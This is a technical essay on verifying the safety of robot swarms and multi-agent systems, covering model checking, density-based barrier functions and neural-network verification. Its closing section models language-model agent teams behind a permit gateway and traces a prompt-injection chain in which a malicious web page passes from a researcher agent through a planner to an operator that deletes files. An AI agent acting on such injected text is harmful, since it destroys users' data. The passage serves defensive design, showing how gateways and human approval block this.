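If a simulation visits a state n times and makes a particular transition from it k times, the usual estimate of that transition's probability is k/n. When k is zero, the transition disappears from the model, although the real swarm may be able to make it. A fitted model can therefore fail the step condition for an over-approximation. PRISM may then search every run of the model and report a risk of exactly zero.

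Averaging can hide violations. An average of 0.4 robots in the amber zone could mean that one robot is there 40% of the time, which is allowed, or that two are there together 20% of the time, which is not.

A confidence interval can allow a model to include a transition that was never observed. If the transition has not occurred in n independent observations, its probability is below 1 − 0.05^(1/n) with 95% confidence, or about 3/n for large n. This upper limit is 0.3% for a thousand observations, 26% for ten and 45% for five.

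The model checker can then search for the worst case within the intervals. Suppose neither robot in the two-robot example entered the zone in 1,000 independent observations. The chance of a violation in the fitted model is then zero. But if the entry probability can be as high as 0.3%, the chance of both robots being in the zone at some point in 100 steps is at most about 0.27%, provided the exit probability of 0.5 is correct.

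For this to be sound, every transition that could physically occur needs an interval, even if nobody has seen it. All the intervals must also be correct at the same time. With 20 unseen transitions, 95% confidence in all of them requires upper limits of about 6/n instead of 3/n. Successive seconds of one run are not independent observations, because a robot in the red zone now will probably still be there a second later.

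Even with correct intervals, the model may add little to the tests used to build it. Suppose 1,000 missions of 200 steps each contain no crash. If the 200,000 steps were independent, the upper limit on the crash probability would be 3/200,000 per step, or about 0.3% per mission. Counting 1,000 crash-free missions gives the same limit without a model. A model is more useful when a violation requires several common events to coincide, as when two robots that often enter the zone are there at the same time. But the result then depends on how well the model describes the way those events are related.

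Intervals from a simulator also account only for chance within that simulator. A thousand runs of the simple cloakroom simulator would probably give a narrow interval around its result of 14 seconds, far from the 73 seconds measured with real robots. Intervals from the five real runs would avoid this problem, but they would be very wide.

### Using the results in a safety case

*AERoS* (Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes a process for collecting such evidence. The process adapts guidance for machine-learning systems to robot swarms and has six stages: defining the scope, writing safety requirements, managing data, designing the swarm's behaviour, verifying it and deploying it. Each stage contributes to a safety case, a structured argument that the evidence supports the safety claims. If a stage reveals a problem, the team can go back to an earlier one.

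The data stage addresses some weaknesses of fitted models. Developers must repeat simulations in different environments and for each type of fault, and record their assumptions about sensors and measurements. At the verification stage, the method depends on the requirement. AERoS recommends probabilistic models for the limit on stationary robots because they can estimate how long robots stay in each state. For broken wheel motors, it suggests simulations or physical tests because the motion of a damaged robot is hard to model. The deployment stage adds tests of the physical swarm and a log of expected differences between testing and everyday use.

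AERoS requires developers to repeat simulations "a sufficient number of times" but does not give a number. Some of its example requirements would need a great many repetitions. A faultless swarm must have fewer than one high-impact collision a day, and this rate may rise by less than 0.1% when a tenth of the robots lose communication. That is less than one extra collision in 1,000 days. A swarm would have to run for about 3,000 days, or more than eight years, without a high-impact collision even to show with 95% confidence that the total rate is below one in 1,000 days.

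## What can be guaranteed when the swarm is treated as a density?

Count vectors work for agents with finitely many local states. For robots moving through continuous space, the equivalent is a density ρ, which gives the share of the swarm per unit of length, area or volume at each point. Integrating ρ over a region gives the share of agents there, and integrating it over all space gives 1.

The equation for the density ρ does not contain the number of agents, so it is as easy to solve for ten thousand drones as for ten. But a proof about the density does not guarantee that the swarm is safe. A finite swarm fluctuates around the smooth density, so it may violate a limit that the density satisfies. Even if the swarm matched the density perfectly, two robots could be about to collide, because the constraint on the density does not constrain individual robots.

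### From one agent's motion to a density equation

Suppose robots drive along an aisle, and every robot at position x has velocity u(x). During a short time Δt, the robots that enter the stretch between a and b are those within u(a)Δt to the left of a, a share of ρ(a)u(a)Δt. A share of ρ(b)u(b)Δt leaves at b. The share between a and b therefore changes at the rate ρ(a)u(a) − ρ(b)u(b). Dividing by the length of the stretch and letting it shrink to a point gives

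∂ρ/∂t = −∂(ρu)/∂x

In two or three dimensions, the right-hand side becomes −∇·(ρu), and the equation is called the continuity equation. If each robot also moves randomly, with diffusion coefficient D, the right-hand side gains the term D∇²ρ, which spreads the density out.

The equation already helps predict crowding. If a steady stream of robots slows from 2 m/s to 1 m/s near a door, ρu must be the same before and after, so the density doubles.

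The derivation requires all agents in the same local state to follow the same rule. If robots control their acceleration, their local state includes their velocity, so ρ is a density over both position and velocity. With 20 cells per dimension, a grid for this density has 160,000 cells for robots in a plane and 64 million for drones in the air. The amount of computation depends on the number of variables in one agent's local state, not on the number of agents.

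### How closely a finite swarm follows the equation

Agents with finitely many local states have a simpler equation. In the earlier example, robots enter a fire exit's buffer zone with probability 0.1 per step and leave it with probability 0.5. The expected share x of robots in the zone then follows

x(t + 1) = 0.1(1 − x(t)) + 0.5x(t)

and settles at 1/6. In a swarm of N independent robots, the actual share varies around 1/6 with a standard deviation of about 0.37/√N. That is 3.7 percentage points for 100 robots and 0.37 for 10,000. Measured in robots, however, the standard deviation grows from 3.7 to 37. A large swarm can reliably meet a limit on the share of robots in the zone, but the equation is useless for enforcing a limit of two.

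Thomas Kurtz proved in the 1970s that a similar approximation works for many systems of interacting agents. Bortolussi and Hillston (2012), in *Fluid Model Checking*, state the theorem for agents that change state at random times. Let X_N(t) be the vector of actual shares in a swarm of N agents, and x(t) the solution of the differential equation for the average change. For any error ε > 0 and any finite time T,

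P(|X_N(t) − x(t)| > ε at some time t ≤ T) → 0 as N → ∞

Each transition must involve a fixed number of agents, the starting shares must converge, and the transition rates must change gradually with the shares. A rule such as "start inspecting only if fewer than 20% of the drones are inspecting" violates the last condition because the rate drops abruptly at 20%.

The theorem gives no minimum swarm size. Explicit error bounds exist, but they depend on T, and Bortolussi and Hillston call them "very loose". A typical bound multiplies the error by e^(LT), where L describes how strongly the rates react to changes in the shares. With L = 0.1 per second, this factor is about 400 after one minute and more than 10¹⁵ after six. Some systems avoid this growth. *Uniform-in-time estimates on corrections to mean field for interacting Brownian particles* (Bernou and Duerinckx, 2025) proves estimates that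 hold uniformly in time for randomly moving particles with smooth, long-range interactions. Robots that swerve only when another robot is very near do not interact in this way.

Massink, Brambilla and colleagues (2013) applied differential equations of this kind to swarm robotics in *On the use of Bio-PEPA for modelling and analysing collective behaviours in swarm robotics*. Bio-PEPA is a modelling language originally designed for biochemistry. It supports random simulation, differential equations and statistical model checking from a single description of a swarm, so differences between the three sets of results cannot come from modelling the robots differently. In the case study, robots collectively choose between a short and a long path by majority.

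In decisions of this kind, if both paths are equally long and the robots start evenly split, the differential equation for the average keeps them evenly split forever. In a real swarm, majority voting amplifies small random differences until nearly every robot is on the same path. This does not contradict Kurtz's theorem, because the theorem only covers a fixed time and larger swarms take longer to leave the even split. But checking the equation for crowding will miss this outcome.

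### One agent in an average crowd

Bortolussi and Hillston use the approximation to check individual agents. Fast simulation, a consequence of Kurtz's theorem, implies that any fixed number of agents in a large enough population behave almost independently, and that the others affect them only through the average shares. A program can therefore solve the differential equation once, then check a small model of one agent whose transition rates vary with time. For example, it can compute the probability that a drone reaches a free charger within ten minutes without running out of battery.

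In their example, clients send requests to servers, with two clients per server. Each client and each server has four local states. With 100 clients and 50 servers, there are about four billion count vectors, while the model of a single client has four states. The approximation was already quite precise for 15 agents in total. *Fluid Model Checking of Timed Properties* (2015) extends the method to further timing requirements on a random agent.

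Single-agent risks add up, so if each of 200 independent drones has a 0.1% chance of entering a forbidden region during a mission, there is an 18% chance that at least one does. Fast simulation keeps k fixed while the population grows, so it does not cover all the agents at once. Multiplying the single-agent risk by 200 gives an upper bound on the risk that any drone enters the region, but it also multiplies the approximation error by 200.

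### Adding a margin for finite swarms

A plan that keeps only the average within a limit may put the average right at the limit, and then a larger swarm is no safer. *Policy Synthesis for Finite Populations of MDP Agents* (Fu and Dubey, 2026) demonstrates this with a fleet of electric vehicles. In each of 12 time steps, no more than half the fleet may charge fast, and the risk of exceeding this limit may be at most 30%. A standard planner put the average at exactly half. At the worst time step, the fleet broke the limit in 45% to 52% of simulated runs, including 51% with 200 vehicles. Fluctuations around the average shrink as the fleet grows, but they remain about equally likely to be above or below it.

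Fu and Dubey's remedy is to compute the variance along with the average. In the buffer-zone example, the variance v of the share in the zone follows

v(t + 1) = 0.4²v(t) + (0.09(1 − x(t)) + 0.25x(t))/N

The term with 0.4² is the variance carried over from earlier fluctuations, and the rest comes from new randomness in that step. The variance settles at 5/(36N), the square of the 0.37/√N above.

Cantelli's inequality bounds the probability that a quantity exceeds a limit. If the quantity has variance v and its average is d below the limit, that probability is at most v/(v + d²). If at most 25% of the robots are allowed in the zone, the bound on the risk of exceeding that limit is 17% for 100 robots and 2% for 1,000. The actual risk for 100 independent robots is 1.2%. The bound is loose because it uses only the average and the variance, and so holds for any distribution.

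With this margin, the average share of fast-charging vehicles fell to around 42%. At the worst time step, the fleet broke the limit in only 6% to 8% of runs with 50 to 200 vehicles. These risks are for a single time step, so the risk of breaking the limit at some point during the 12 steps can be higher. The planner's objective, which rewards charging, fell by 8% for 50 vehicles and 4% for 200. When agents react to the density, the formulas for the average and variance are only approximate. Fu and Dubey prove that the guarantee still holds if the margin also includes verified bounds on both approximation errors.

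### Thermostats with a computed error

Esmaeil Zadeh Soudjani and Abate (2013), in *Aggregation and Control of Populations of Thermostatically Controlled Loads by Formal Abstractions*, calculate an explicit error bound for a large population of cooling devices. Each device switches on above one temperature and off below another, and its temperature also varies randomly. An energy provider wants to predict and control their total power consumption.

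Their method has two steps. It first divides the temperature range into narrow bins, which turns each device into a finite model, and then counts the devices in each bin and mode. For identical devices, the counting step is exact, as it was for the robots near the fire exit. All of the error in the expected power comes from the bins. After K time steps it is at most

nP(K − 1)((K − 2)ε/2 + 0.8aw/σ)

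Here n is the number of devices, P the power one device uses when on, w the bin width and σ the standard deviation of the temperature noise. The factor a, which is below 1, describes how much of a device's temperature carries over to the next step, and ε accounts for temperatures outside the modelled range.

This bound can require very narrow bins. Suppose a is close to 1, σ is 0.1 °C and ε is negligible. Guaranteeing an error of at most 1% of the maximum load after 61 steps then requires bins about 0.00002 °C wide, or 48,000 per degree. Adding devices does not help, because the bound grows in proportion to n. The actual error may be far smaller, and the paper also gives a tighter bound that the program computes bin by bin.

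The bound also applies only to the expected power. To show that the devices rarely overload a transformer, an engineer has to add a margin for random fluctuations, as Fu and Dubey do.

The result is weaker if the devices differ. A well-insulated refrigerator and a badly insulated one can be in the same bin but warm up at different rates, so the counts no longer determine what happens next. Esmaeil Zadeh Soudjani and Abate offer two approximations. The first averages over all devices, but its error in the temperature model can only be measured empirically, using the enormous composed model that the method was meant to avoid. The second puts similar devices into groups, which again allows a bound on the error if small differences between devices cause only small differences in their transition probabilities.

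### One barrier for the whole distribution

Even with a perfect density model, the guarantee covers only what the constraint on the density requires. *Mean-Field Control Barrier Functions* (Wu Fung and Nurbekyan, 2024) applies the ordinary barrier condition, which limits how fast a safety value may fall, to a value computed from the density.

A simple example uses a function φ(x) that is large near an obstacle and falls smoothly to zero further away. The barrier is H = ε − ∫φρ dx, which is non-negative as long as the average of φ over the swarm is at most ε. Substituting the continuity equation into dH/dt and integrating by parts gives dH/dt = −∫(∇φ · u)ρ dx. For N agents with positions xᵢ and velocities uᵢ, the barrier condition is therefore

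(1/N) Σ ∇φ(xᵢ) · uᵢ ≤ a(H)

with a as in the ordinary condition. As with pairwise barriers, a program changes the planned velocities as little as possible to satisfy this inequality. Wu Fung and Nurbekyan compare it with the roughly n² inequalities needed to constrain every agent and every pair. That would be 40,000 for 200 agents, or about half as many if each pair is counted only once.

The inequality limits only a sum over the agents, so one agent can drive straight at the obstacle if enough others move away from it.

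In their own examples, the barrier uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of the distance between two distributions. It relies on a kernel K(x, y), such as a Gaussian function that is 1 when x and y coincide and close to 0 when they are far apart. If the swarm has to avoid a single point y, then

MMD² = average of K(xᵢ, xⱼ) + 1 − 2 × average of K(xᵢ, y)

where the first average includes each agent paired with itself. For 200 agents that are far from one another and from y, MMD² is 0.005 + 1 − 0 = 1.005. Now suppose 199 agents bunch tightly together far away while the last one hits the obstacle. MMD² is then about 0.99 + 1 − 0.01 = 1.98. The swarm with the collision counts as farther from the obstacle, so any threshold that accepts the safe swarm accepts this one too.

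Wu Fung and Nurbekyan ran simulations with up to 200 agents that avoided an approaching object or followed a moving one. The barrier stayed non-negative throughout. Although the paper presents the method as a way to replace pairwise distance constraints between agents, both tests constrained only the distance between the swarm and an outside object.

### Limits at every point

Gao, Pascual and colleagues (2026), in *Banach Control Barrier Functions for Large-Scale Swarm Control*, state exactly what some density constraints mean for agents drawn independently from ρ:

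- If the share of ρ within a safety distance of an obstacle is at most ε, a random agent is that close with probability at most ε.
- If the integral of ρ(x)ρ(y) over all pairs of points closer than d is at most ε, two random agents are that close with probability at most ε.

They also introduce barriers whose value is a function of position instead of a single number. For a density cap, the barrier is ρmax(x) − ρ(x), and the barrier condition must hold at every point x, so empty space in one place can no longer offset crowding in another. The name "Banach" refers to the kind of mathematical space that contains such functions.

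In a one-dimensional simulation, a swarm moved from a bell curve around 0 to a uniform density between 10 and 14. Between 3 and 7, the density had to stay at or below 0.2, below both its initial peak of 0.4 and its final value of 0.25. The controller slowed the swarm and spread it out before this stretch, then let it contract afterwards.

Gao and colleagues also derive a version of the density controller in which each agent estimates the density from neighbours within communication range. They prove that its velocities approach those of the original controller as the number of agents grows and the range shrinks, but they give no error bound for a swarm of a particular size.

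### Two hundred agents

A swarm of 200 agents has 19,900 pairs. If the probability that a random pair is too close is 0.001, then on average 19,900 × 0.001 = 19.9 pairs are too close. This average is correct whether or not the pairs are independent. If they were independent, the probability that no pair is too close would be about two in a billion.

The risk for all pairs is usually bounded by adding up their individual risks, which is called a union bound. To be 99% sure that no pair is too close, the risk per pair must be at most 0.01/19,900, or about 5 × 10⁻⁷. This limit is 2,000 times stricter than 0.001 and covers only a single moment.

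Such a strict limit requires a lot of space. Gao and colleagues show that a pair's risk is at most ε if the density never exceeds ε divided by the area of a circle of radius d. For d = 1 metre, a uniform density must cover about 3,100 square metres when ε = 0.001, and more than six square kilometres when ε = 5 × 10⁻⁷.

Yet 200 robots need far less space than that to stay a metre apart. On 3,100 square metres, they could stand in a square grid with almost 4 metres between neighbours. Random positions would give the same smooth density, but about 20 pairs would be less than a metre apart. The density does not record how the robots are arranged relative to one another, so even an exact solution of its equation cannot guarantee a minimum distance.

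If the density is made of the actual positions of 200 robots, each robot accounts for exactly 0.5% of it, so a forbidden region with less than 0.5% of the density contains no robots. With a smooth density, a region with 0.5% contains one robot on average.

### Random motion

*Mean-field control barrier functions for stochastic multi-agent systems* (Tomaselli, Maffettone and colleagues, 2026) extends these barriers to agents that also move randomly. It adds a term to the barrier condition for the average effect of the noise. When velocities are bounded, random motion immediately gives each agent some chance of being anywhere, so the controller can keep the density in a danger zone small but not at zero.

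The barrier limits the overlap between the swarm and the danger zones, measured with a Gaussian kernel. In one test, 720 agents had to spread evenly over a square while avoiding five discs. Over 50 simulations, the average share of agents inside the discs stayed close to zero. In another test, 100 leaders drove 720 followers into a goal region. Without the barrier, more than 12% of the leaders and at times more than 4% of the followers were in danger zones. With it, both shares stayed close to zero, but 96.9% of the followers reached the goal region, compared with 99.9% without it.

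The theorem guarantees much less than the simulations achieved. In the test with five discs, the overlap had to stay below 0.01. An agent on the edge of a disc has an overlap of only about 0.027, so this limit guarantees only that fewer than about 37% of the agents are inside the discs. To guarantee that none of the 720 agents is inside, the limit would have to be below 0.00004. Tomaselli and colleagues acknowledge that the theoretical limit is conservative and treat it as a setting to tune. The near-zero shares are therefore an experimental result, and even a share of 0.1% would mean an average of 0.7 agents inside the discs.

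### When agents control their acceleration

If a barrier depends only on positions and the agents control their accelerations, the barrier's first derivative contains velocities but no accelerations. The ordinary condition then gives the controller nothing to adjust. Nurbekyan and Wu Fung (2026), in *Higher-Order Mean-Field Control Barrier Functions*, solve this by applying the condition twice. From the barrier h₀, they define

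h₁ = dh₀/dt + a₁(h₀)

h₂ = dh₁/dt + a₂(h₁)

and choose accelerations that keep h₂ non-negative. If h₀ and h₁ start non-negative, h₁ stays non-negative by the usual barrier argument, and therefore so does h₀.

They tested this on 100 simulated robots that had to cross a plane with a disc-shaped obstacle of radius 1. One barrier limited the average kernel value between the robots and the disc to 0.001. A robot on the disc's edge alone adds about 0.0017 to this average, so the limit keeps all 100 robots out. In a swarm of 200, that robot would add only 0.0008, and the same limit would let it touch the disc. A designer who wants to protect every agent must therefore tighten the limit as the swarm grows.

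A second barrier limited crowding by keeping the average kernel value between robots below 0.35. This prevents the whole swarm from collapsing onto its target, but it would allow 58 of the 100 robots to occupy the same point if the rest were far apart. Nurbekyan and Wu Fung say their runs do not establish a minimum distance between every pair of robots, or safety between the recorded times. The simulation also put no limit on the robots' accelerations, so it does not show whether real robots could brake or turn hard enough.

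### Adding constraints on individual agents

Density guarantees suit requirements about shares of the swarm, such as a cap on crowding at a door, a minimum number of drones per district or a limit on total power. Checking these requirements still takes margins for fluctuations and modelling errors. The cloakroom's 10% limit on stationary robots would suit a density model with 500 robots, but not with five. The cloakroom's ban on entering the red zone needs a guarantee for each robot at any swarm size.

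A designer can combine a density barrier, which controls crowding and coverage, with pairwise barriers, which keep nearby robots apart. The proof of a minimum distance then does not depend on the density. It also does not require 19,900 active inequalities, because Wang and colleagues showed that distant pairs can be ignored. *Multi-Scale Control of Large Agent Populations* (2026) lists spacing between agents among the constraints that real deployments have to meet, and describes density barriers as still under development.

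Adding pairwise barriers, however, can weaken the density guarantee. When a robot brakes or swerves to avoid a neighbour, it departs from the velocity set by the density controller, and the swarm may become more crowded than planned. The controller therefore has to satisfy the density and pairwise inequalities together, and sometimes no velocities satisfy both. At a crowded door, for example, robots may have to leave through a gap to satisfy the density barrier, but entering that gap would violate the pairwise barriers.

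Some conflicts can be predicted from the spacing the robots must keep. Robots that must stay 2 metres apart cannot exceed about 0.29 robots per square metre over a large area, even in the densest possible arrangement, so a plan that requires a higher density there is impossible. A plan with a density close to this limit leaves the robots almost no room to move.

For agents with random motion, *A Time-to-Collision Barrier Function Approach to Collision Avoidance for Stochastic Systems* (2026) uses a barrier on the joint state. If the agents' dynamics are independent, the terms of the barrier condition that involve their motion and commands split into one part per agent, each using only that agent's dynamics. The guarantee still covers the joint state, but it is probabilistic. In the simplest case, the risk over a mission of length T is at most γ + βT, where γ bounds the barrier's starting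 value and β bounds its average rate of growth. With γ = 0.001 and β = 0.00001 per second, the bound is 0.16% for one minute and 3.7% for an hour.

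## Do these methods work when neural networks or language models control the agents?

An engineer can copy a hand-written rule such as "start only if fewer than two others are inspecting" into a model. A neural network contains no such rule to copy. It turns sensor readings into commands through many multiplications and additions with learned numbers, and nobody can tell from these numbers when a drone will brake.

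A box or a count vector stands for many joint states, so a sound model must cover every command the network could output in any of them. This requires bounds on the network's output over whole regions of inputs. Running the network on a million sample inputs is not enough, because it may behave differently on the inputs between them.

### Bounding a network over a region

In many networks, each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and replaces a negative result with zero, an operation called ReLU. Interval propagation carries the smallest and largest possible values through the network, one layer at a time.

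Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, give an example with two neurons and an output that depends on its own previous value:

y₁ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

y₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

z(t) = ReLU(y₁ − y₂ + z(t − 1)), with z(0) = 0

Suppose x₁ and x₂ are sensor readings between 0 and 1, and z is a drone's speed, which must not exceed 2 m/s. The difference x₂ − x₁ is between −1 and 1, so y₁ is between 0 and 1. The sum x₁ + x₂ is between 0 and 2, and so is y₂. Then y₁ − y₂ is between −2 and 1, and the speed after one step is between 0 and 1. Each further step raises the upper bound by 1, to 2 after two steps and 3 after three, so the bounds prove that the drone stays within the speed limit for two steps but not for the third.

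In fact, the drone never moves. The difference y₁ − y₂ equals −2x₁ when x₂ ≥ x₁ and −(x₁ + x₂) otherwise. Neither can be positive, so z is always 0. Interval propagation raises the false alarm because it treats y₁ and y₂ as independent. It combines y₁ = 1 with y₂ = 0, but y₁ is 1 only when x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, and then y₂ is also 1.

Smaller regions give tighter bounds. Dividing each input's range into k equal parts reduces the bound for the first step from 1 to 1/k but requires k² calculations. This soon becomes impractical with more inputs. A controller that reads four variables from each of eight agents has 32 inputs, and even halving each range produces about four billion regions.

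Mixed-integer linear programming avoids the false alarm by keeping the relation between the neurons. If v is a neuron's weighted sum and M is at least as large as |v| can be, then y = ReLU(v) is equivalent to

y ≥ 0, y ≥ v, y ≤ Mδ, y ≤ v + M(1 − δ)

where δ is 0 or 1. A solver then looks for the largest z that satisfies all these constraints, and in the example it finds 0. The difficulty is that n neurons have up to 2ⁿ combinations of δ. Interval bounds can remove many of them. Since x₁ + x₂ is never negative, for instance, y₂ is simply x₁ + x₂ and needs no δ. Hosseini and colleagues combine the two methods in this way.

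### Teams with small networks

*Formal verification of neural agents in non-deterministic environments* (Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues, 2021) translates questions about a limited number of steps into such programs. Without that limit, the problem is undecidable. A related toolkit, VENMAS, handles several neural agents. Its developers applied it to two aircraft, each with nine collision-avoidance networks of seven hidden layers and 45 neurons per layer. They checked, among other things, whether one pilot has a strategy that guarantees the aircraft are more than 100 feet apart vertically after a given number of seconds.

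Hosseini and colleagues compared three generations of methods on a simulated lunar lander whose network has two recurrent layers of 32 neurons. Recurrent layers have a memory, like z in the example. The requirement limited the lander's tilt after a given number of steps:

| Steps | 2019 method | 2023 method | 2025 method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 195–211 s | 13–20 s | 0.1 s |
| 5 | 7,972–8,649 s | 78–84 s | 50–56 s |
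| 10 | over 10,000 s | 1,392–2,241 s | 396–553 s |

Interval bounds alone were enough to answer the two-step questions, but not the ten-step ones. At ten steps, the newest method was about four times as fast as its predecessor, which is less than the "order of magnitude" speedup the paper reports for longer runs.

For requirements without a time limit, Hosseini and colleagues look for an inductive invariant, a set of states that contains every starting state and that no transition leaves. They used this method to prove that a network with two layers of 16 neurons keeps a pole balanced on a cart forever. For a network with one layer of 32 neurons, their program proved the strictest limit on the pole's angle in 41 seconds but ran out of time on two looser limits, even though the strictest limit implies them. All these results are for a simplified model of the physics, in which piecewise linear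 approximations replace the trigonometric functions. A proof for the original equations would also have to account for the approximation error.

Their only multi-agent test had two or four agents, each with two recurrent layers of eight neurons, and covered up to nine steps. The agents were supposed to spread out over landmarks without colliding, but neither property checked was about collisions. One property was that the first agent reaches a landmark and stays there, and the other was that it keeps returning to one. As printed, the first property held and the second failed, which is impossible because an agent that stays at a landmark also satisfies the second property. The two formulas are probably swapped. The running time grew almost exponentially with the number of steps.

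### Any number of neural agents

*Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (Kouvaros, Botoeva and De Bonis-Campbell, 2024) extends counter abstraction to neural agents. As in the earlier work by Kouvaros and Lomuscio, it models a few agents in full and records only which local states the others occupy. Each agent uses a neural network to interpret its observations, and hand-written rules then determine which actions are available. All agents act at once, and the outcome may depend on which actions occur but not on how many agents take each one.

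Under these restrictions, extra agents can copy others, so a larger swarm can reproduce everything a smaller one does. Kouvaros and colleagues prove that, for any fixed number of steps, some real swarm can reproduce everything the abstract model does. A safety requirement on m agents therefore holds for every swarm of more than m agents if it holds in the abstract model, and fails in all sufficiently large swarms if it fails there.

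The method was tested on a game in which agents guard a colony. Each agent starts with three health points and can have at most four. Guarding uses up two points, and resting restores one if another agent is guarding. If nobody guards, every agent loses three points. An agent with no points left dies. A neural network helps determine whether an agent volunteers to guard. It has two hidden layers of four neurons and was trained with four agents.

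The safety requirement that two or three given agents are always alive after k steps fails after one step, because all volunteers may decide to rest. The abstract check took 0.66 seconds for two agents and one step, but almost 37 minutes for three agents and five steps. It exceeded the one-hour limit for three agents and six steps.

The team also checked whether two agents *can* both survive for k steps. These are the times for swarms of fixed size:

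| Agents | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps | 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.09 s, yes | 1.46 s, no | 5.49 s, no | 61 s, no |
| 3 | 0.13 s, yes | 0.30 s, yes | 0.52 s, yes | 133 s, yes |
| 6 | 5.09 s, yes | 17.58 s, yes | over 1 hour | over 1 hour |

The results for two agents can be confirmed by hand. If they take turns guarding, their health goes from (3, 3) to (1, 4) and then to (2, 2). Whichever agent guards next dies, and if neither guards, both die. Three agents can take turns indefinitely. The method shows that three or more agents are enough at each number of steps checked, but this only means that a good run exists, which does not guarantee safety.

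The test also provides little evidence about larger networks. This network's only input is the agent's health, which has five possible values, so a table with five rows could replace it.

### A barrier learned from eight agents

In *GCBF+*, Zhang, So and colleagues (2024) train a barrier function instead of designing one by hand. They represent the swarm as a graph that connects each agent to the agents and obstacle points within its sensing radius. One network computes an agent's barrier value h from its own state and its neighbours' states. A second network with the same structure computes the agent's command.

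Their theorem covers swarms of any size. Suppose h satisfies the barrier condition for every agent in every joint state, and no agent is in a collision when all values of h are non-negative. Then if all the values start non-negative, no agent ever collides. An earlier version, *Neural Graph Control Barrier Functions Guided Distributed Collision-avoidance Multi-agent Control* (2023), proved safety only for a given number of agents. To cover every size, the new proof must handle neighbours that enter and leave an agent's sensing radius. It therefore requires a neighbour's influence on h to fade smoothly to zero at the edge of that radius, so that h does not jump.

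Training does not establish that the network satisfies these conditions. It reduces penalties at sampled states, which in simplified form are:

- max(0, 0.02 − dh/dt − h) at every sampled state
- max(0, 0.02 − h) at states labelled safe
- max(0, 0.02 + h) at states labelled unsafe

If all penalties are zero, the barrier condition holds at the samples with a margin of 0.02, but it may fail between them. Suppose dh/dt + h changes by at most 0.02 when no variable changes by more than 0.02. A proof by sampling then needs a sample within 0.02 of every state in every variable, which takes 25 values per variable if each ranges from 0 to 1. Eight agents with four variables each would need 25³², or about 5 × 10⁴⁴, samples.

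There are other gaps between the trained network and the theorem. The program estimates dh/dt from the change in h over one time step. In most of the tests, it labels a state safe if the current controller avoids collisions for the next 32 steps, which is about one second. The influence of distant neighbours approaches zero but never reaches it, because the network computes it with a softmax, whose outputs are always positive. Zhang and colleagues call formal verification of the trained network "difficult, if not impossible". The survey *Learning Safe Control for Multi-Robot Systems* (Garg, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) likewise says that learned certificates have safety guarantees in theory but not in practice.

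The evidence for the trained controllers therefore comes from tests. All were trained in simulation with eight agents and eight obstacles:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| 6 real drones swapping places, 32 trials | no collisions |
| 6 real drones with fixed obstacles, 8 trials | all successful |
| 256 simulated agents, 128 obstacles | over 98% of agents reached their goals safely |
| 1,024 simulated agents, 128 obstacles | over 98% of agents reached their goals safely |
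| more than 1,000 simulated agents, overall figure | over 80% of agents avoided collisions |

These are percentages of agents, not of runs. With 1,024 agents, a 98% success rate means that about 20 collided or missed their goals, and an 80% safety rate means that about 205 collided. In the two-dimensional obstacle tests, the area grew with the swarm to keep the density at one agent per square unit, so the similar results for 256 and 1,024 agents do not show what happens in a more crowded space. When Zhang and colleagues put more agents into the same area, fewer of them reached their goals, partly because they blocked one another.

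For comparison, Zhang and colleagues simulated the hand-designed barrier by Wang and colleagues, including its braking fallback. Nearly all agents avoided collisions, but many did not reach their goals. Zhang's team suspects the remaining collisions came from the simulation's discrete time steps, since the safety proof assumes continuous time.

A designer can also let a verified module override the learned controller, as in the Simplex architecture. The proof is then about the module and doesn't require bounds on the network's behavior.

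### Replacing a network with an assumption

Some networks are too large to bound, or have inputs that are too hard to describe. The number of possible 224 × 224 pixel colour images has more than 362,000 digits. *Abstractions for Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems* (Hsieh, 2023) replaces the camera and its network with an assumption, such as a limit on the error in an estimated position. A formal proof shows that the system is safe if the assumption holds, and simulations estimate how often it does. Hsieh applied this method to systems including a drone formation that relies on cameras.

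The proof applies only while the network satisfies the assumption, and the simulations estimate how often the network violates it. At ten images per second, violations in 0.1% of images would mean an average of 36 an hour. The estimate applies only to conditions like those in the simulations, so fog or a new camera may invalidate it.

### A finite model of a language-model team

Language models have billions of parameters, while the networks verified above have at most a few hundred neurons, so claims about what a language model will write rest on tests and monitoring. But a team of these agents can act on the outside world only through tools, and ordinary software can control access to those tools.

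Suppose ten language-model agents maintain a website, and at most two may change the live version at once. A gateway program receives every tool call and hands out two permits. In a finite model of this system, each agent is idle, preparing a change or making one, and the gateway's state is the number of free permits. The finite model lets every agent request anything at any time, so it covers whatever the language model might write.

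This is the same model as the drones with their permit server, so the limit holds for any number of agents. It also holds if somebody replaces the language model or an attacker takes over all ten agents. For the guarantee to hold, the gateway must handle one request at a time and be the only way to change the website.

The guarantee doesn't cover the quality of the changes, so an agent with a permit can still delete the home page. It also doesn't ensure progress, because two agents may keep their permits forever.

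A different finite model can track how outside text spreads. Suppose a researcher agent reads web pages and reports to a planner, which sends instructions to an operator that can delete files. For each agent, the model records only whether outside text may have influenced it, which gives 2³ = 8 joint states. An agent that receives a message from an influenced agent becomes influenced, and an influenced agent may make any call its permissions allow.

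A search finds a violation in four steps: the researcher reads a malicious page, the planner reads the researcher's report, the operator reads the planner's instructions, and the operator deletes files. This may be a false alarm, because the planner might ignore the malicious text, but the abstract model does not describe the planner's judgement. If the gateway refuses every deletion that a person has not approved, the violation disappears whichever language model controls the agents. The proof then assumes that the operator cannot forge an approval, but not that the person will make good decisions.

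| Part of the team | What such a model can cover | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| messages | who can send what type of message to whom | whether the text is true or persuasive |
| permissions | which calls the gateway accepts from each agent | whether an accepted call is a good idea |
| tool calls | the effects written into the model | other effects, such as a script that starts another program |

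### Same weights, different contexts

Copies of a language model have the same weights, but each has its own context: its instructions, the messages it has received and the results of its tool calls. The context affects what the model writes next, so it is part of the agent's local state. Hosseini and colleagues similarly include a recurrent network's memory in the state they verify.

Two copies that are both "preparing a change" may therefore behave differently if only one has read a malicious page. Counting them together is sound if the model allows each to do everything that either could do. The permit model does this by allowing every request. But a model that assigns the same probability of a harmful request to all agents in the same state may get that probability wrong for both copies.

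Recording the full context is impractical. Language models process text in pieces called tokens, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible contexts of 1,000 tokens.

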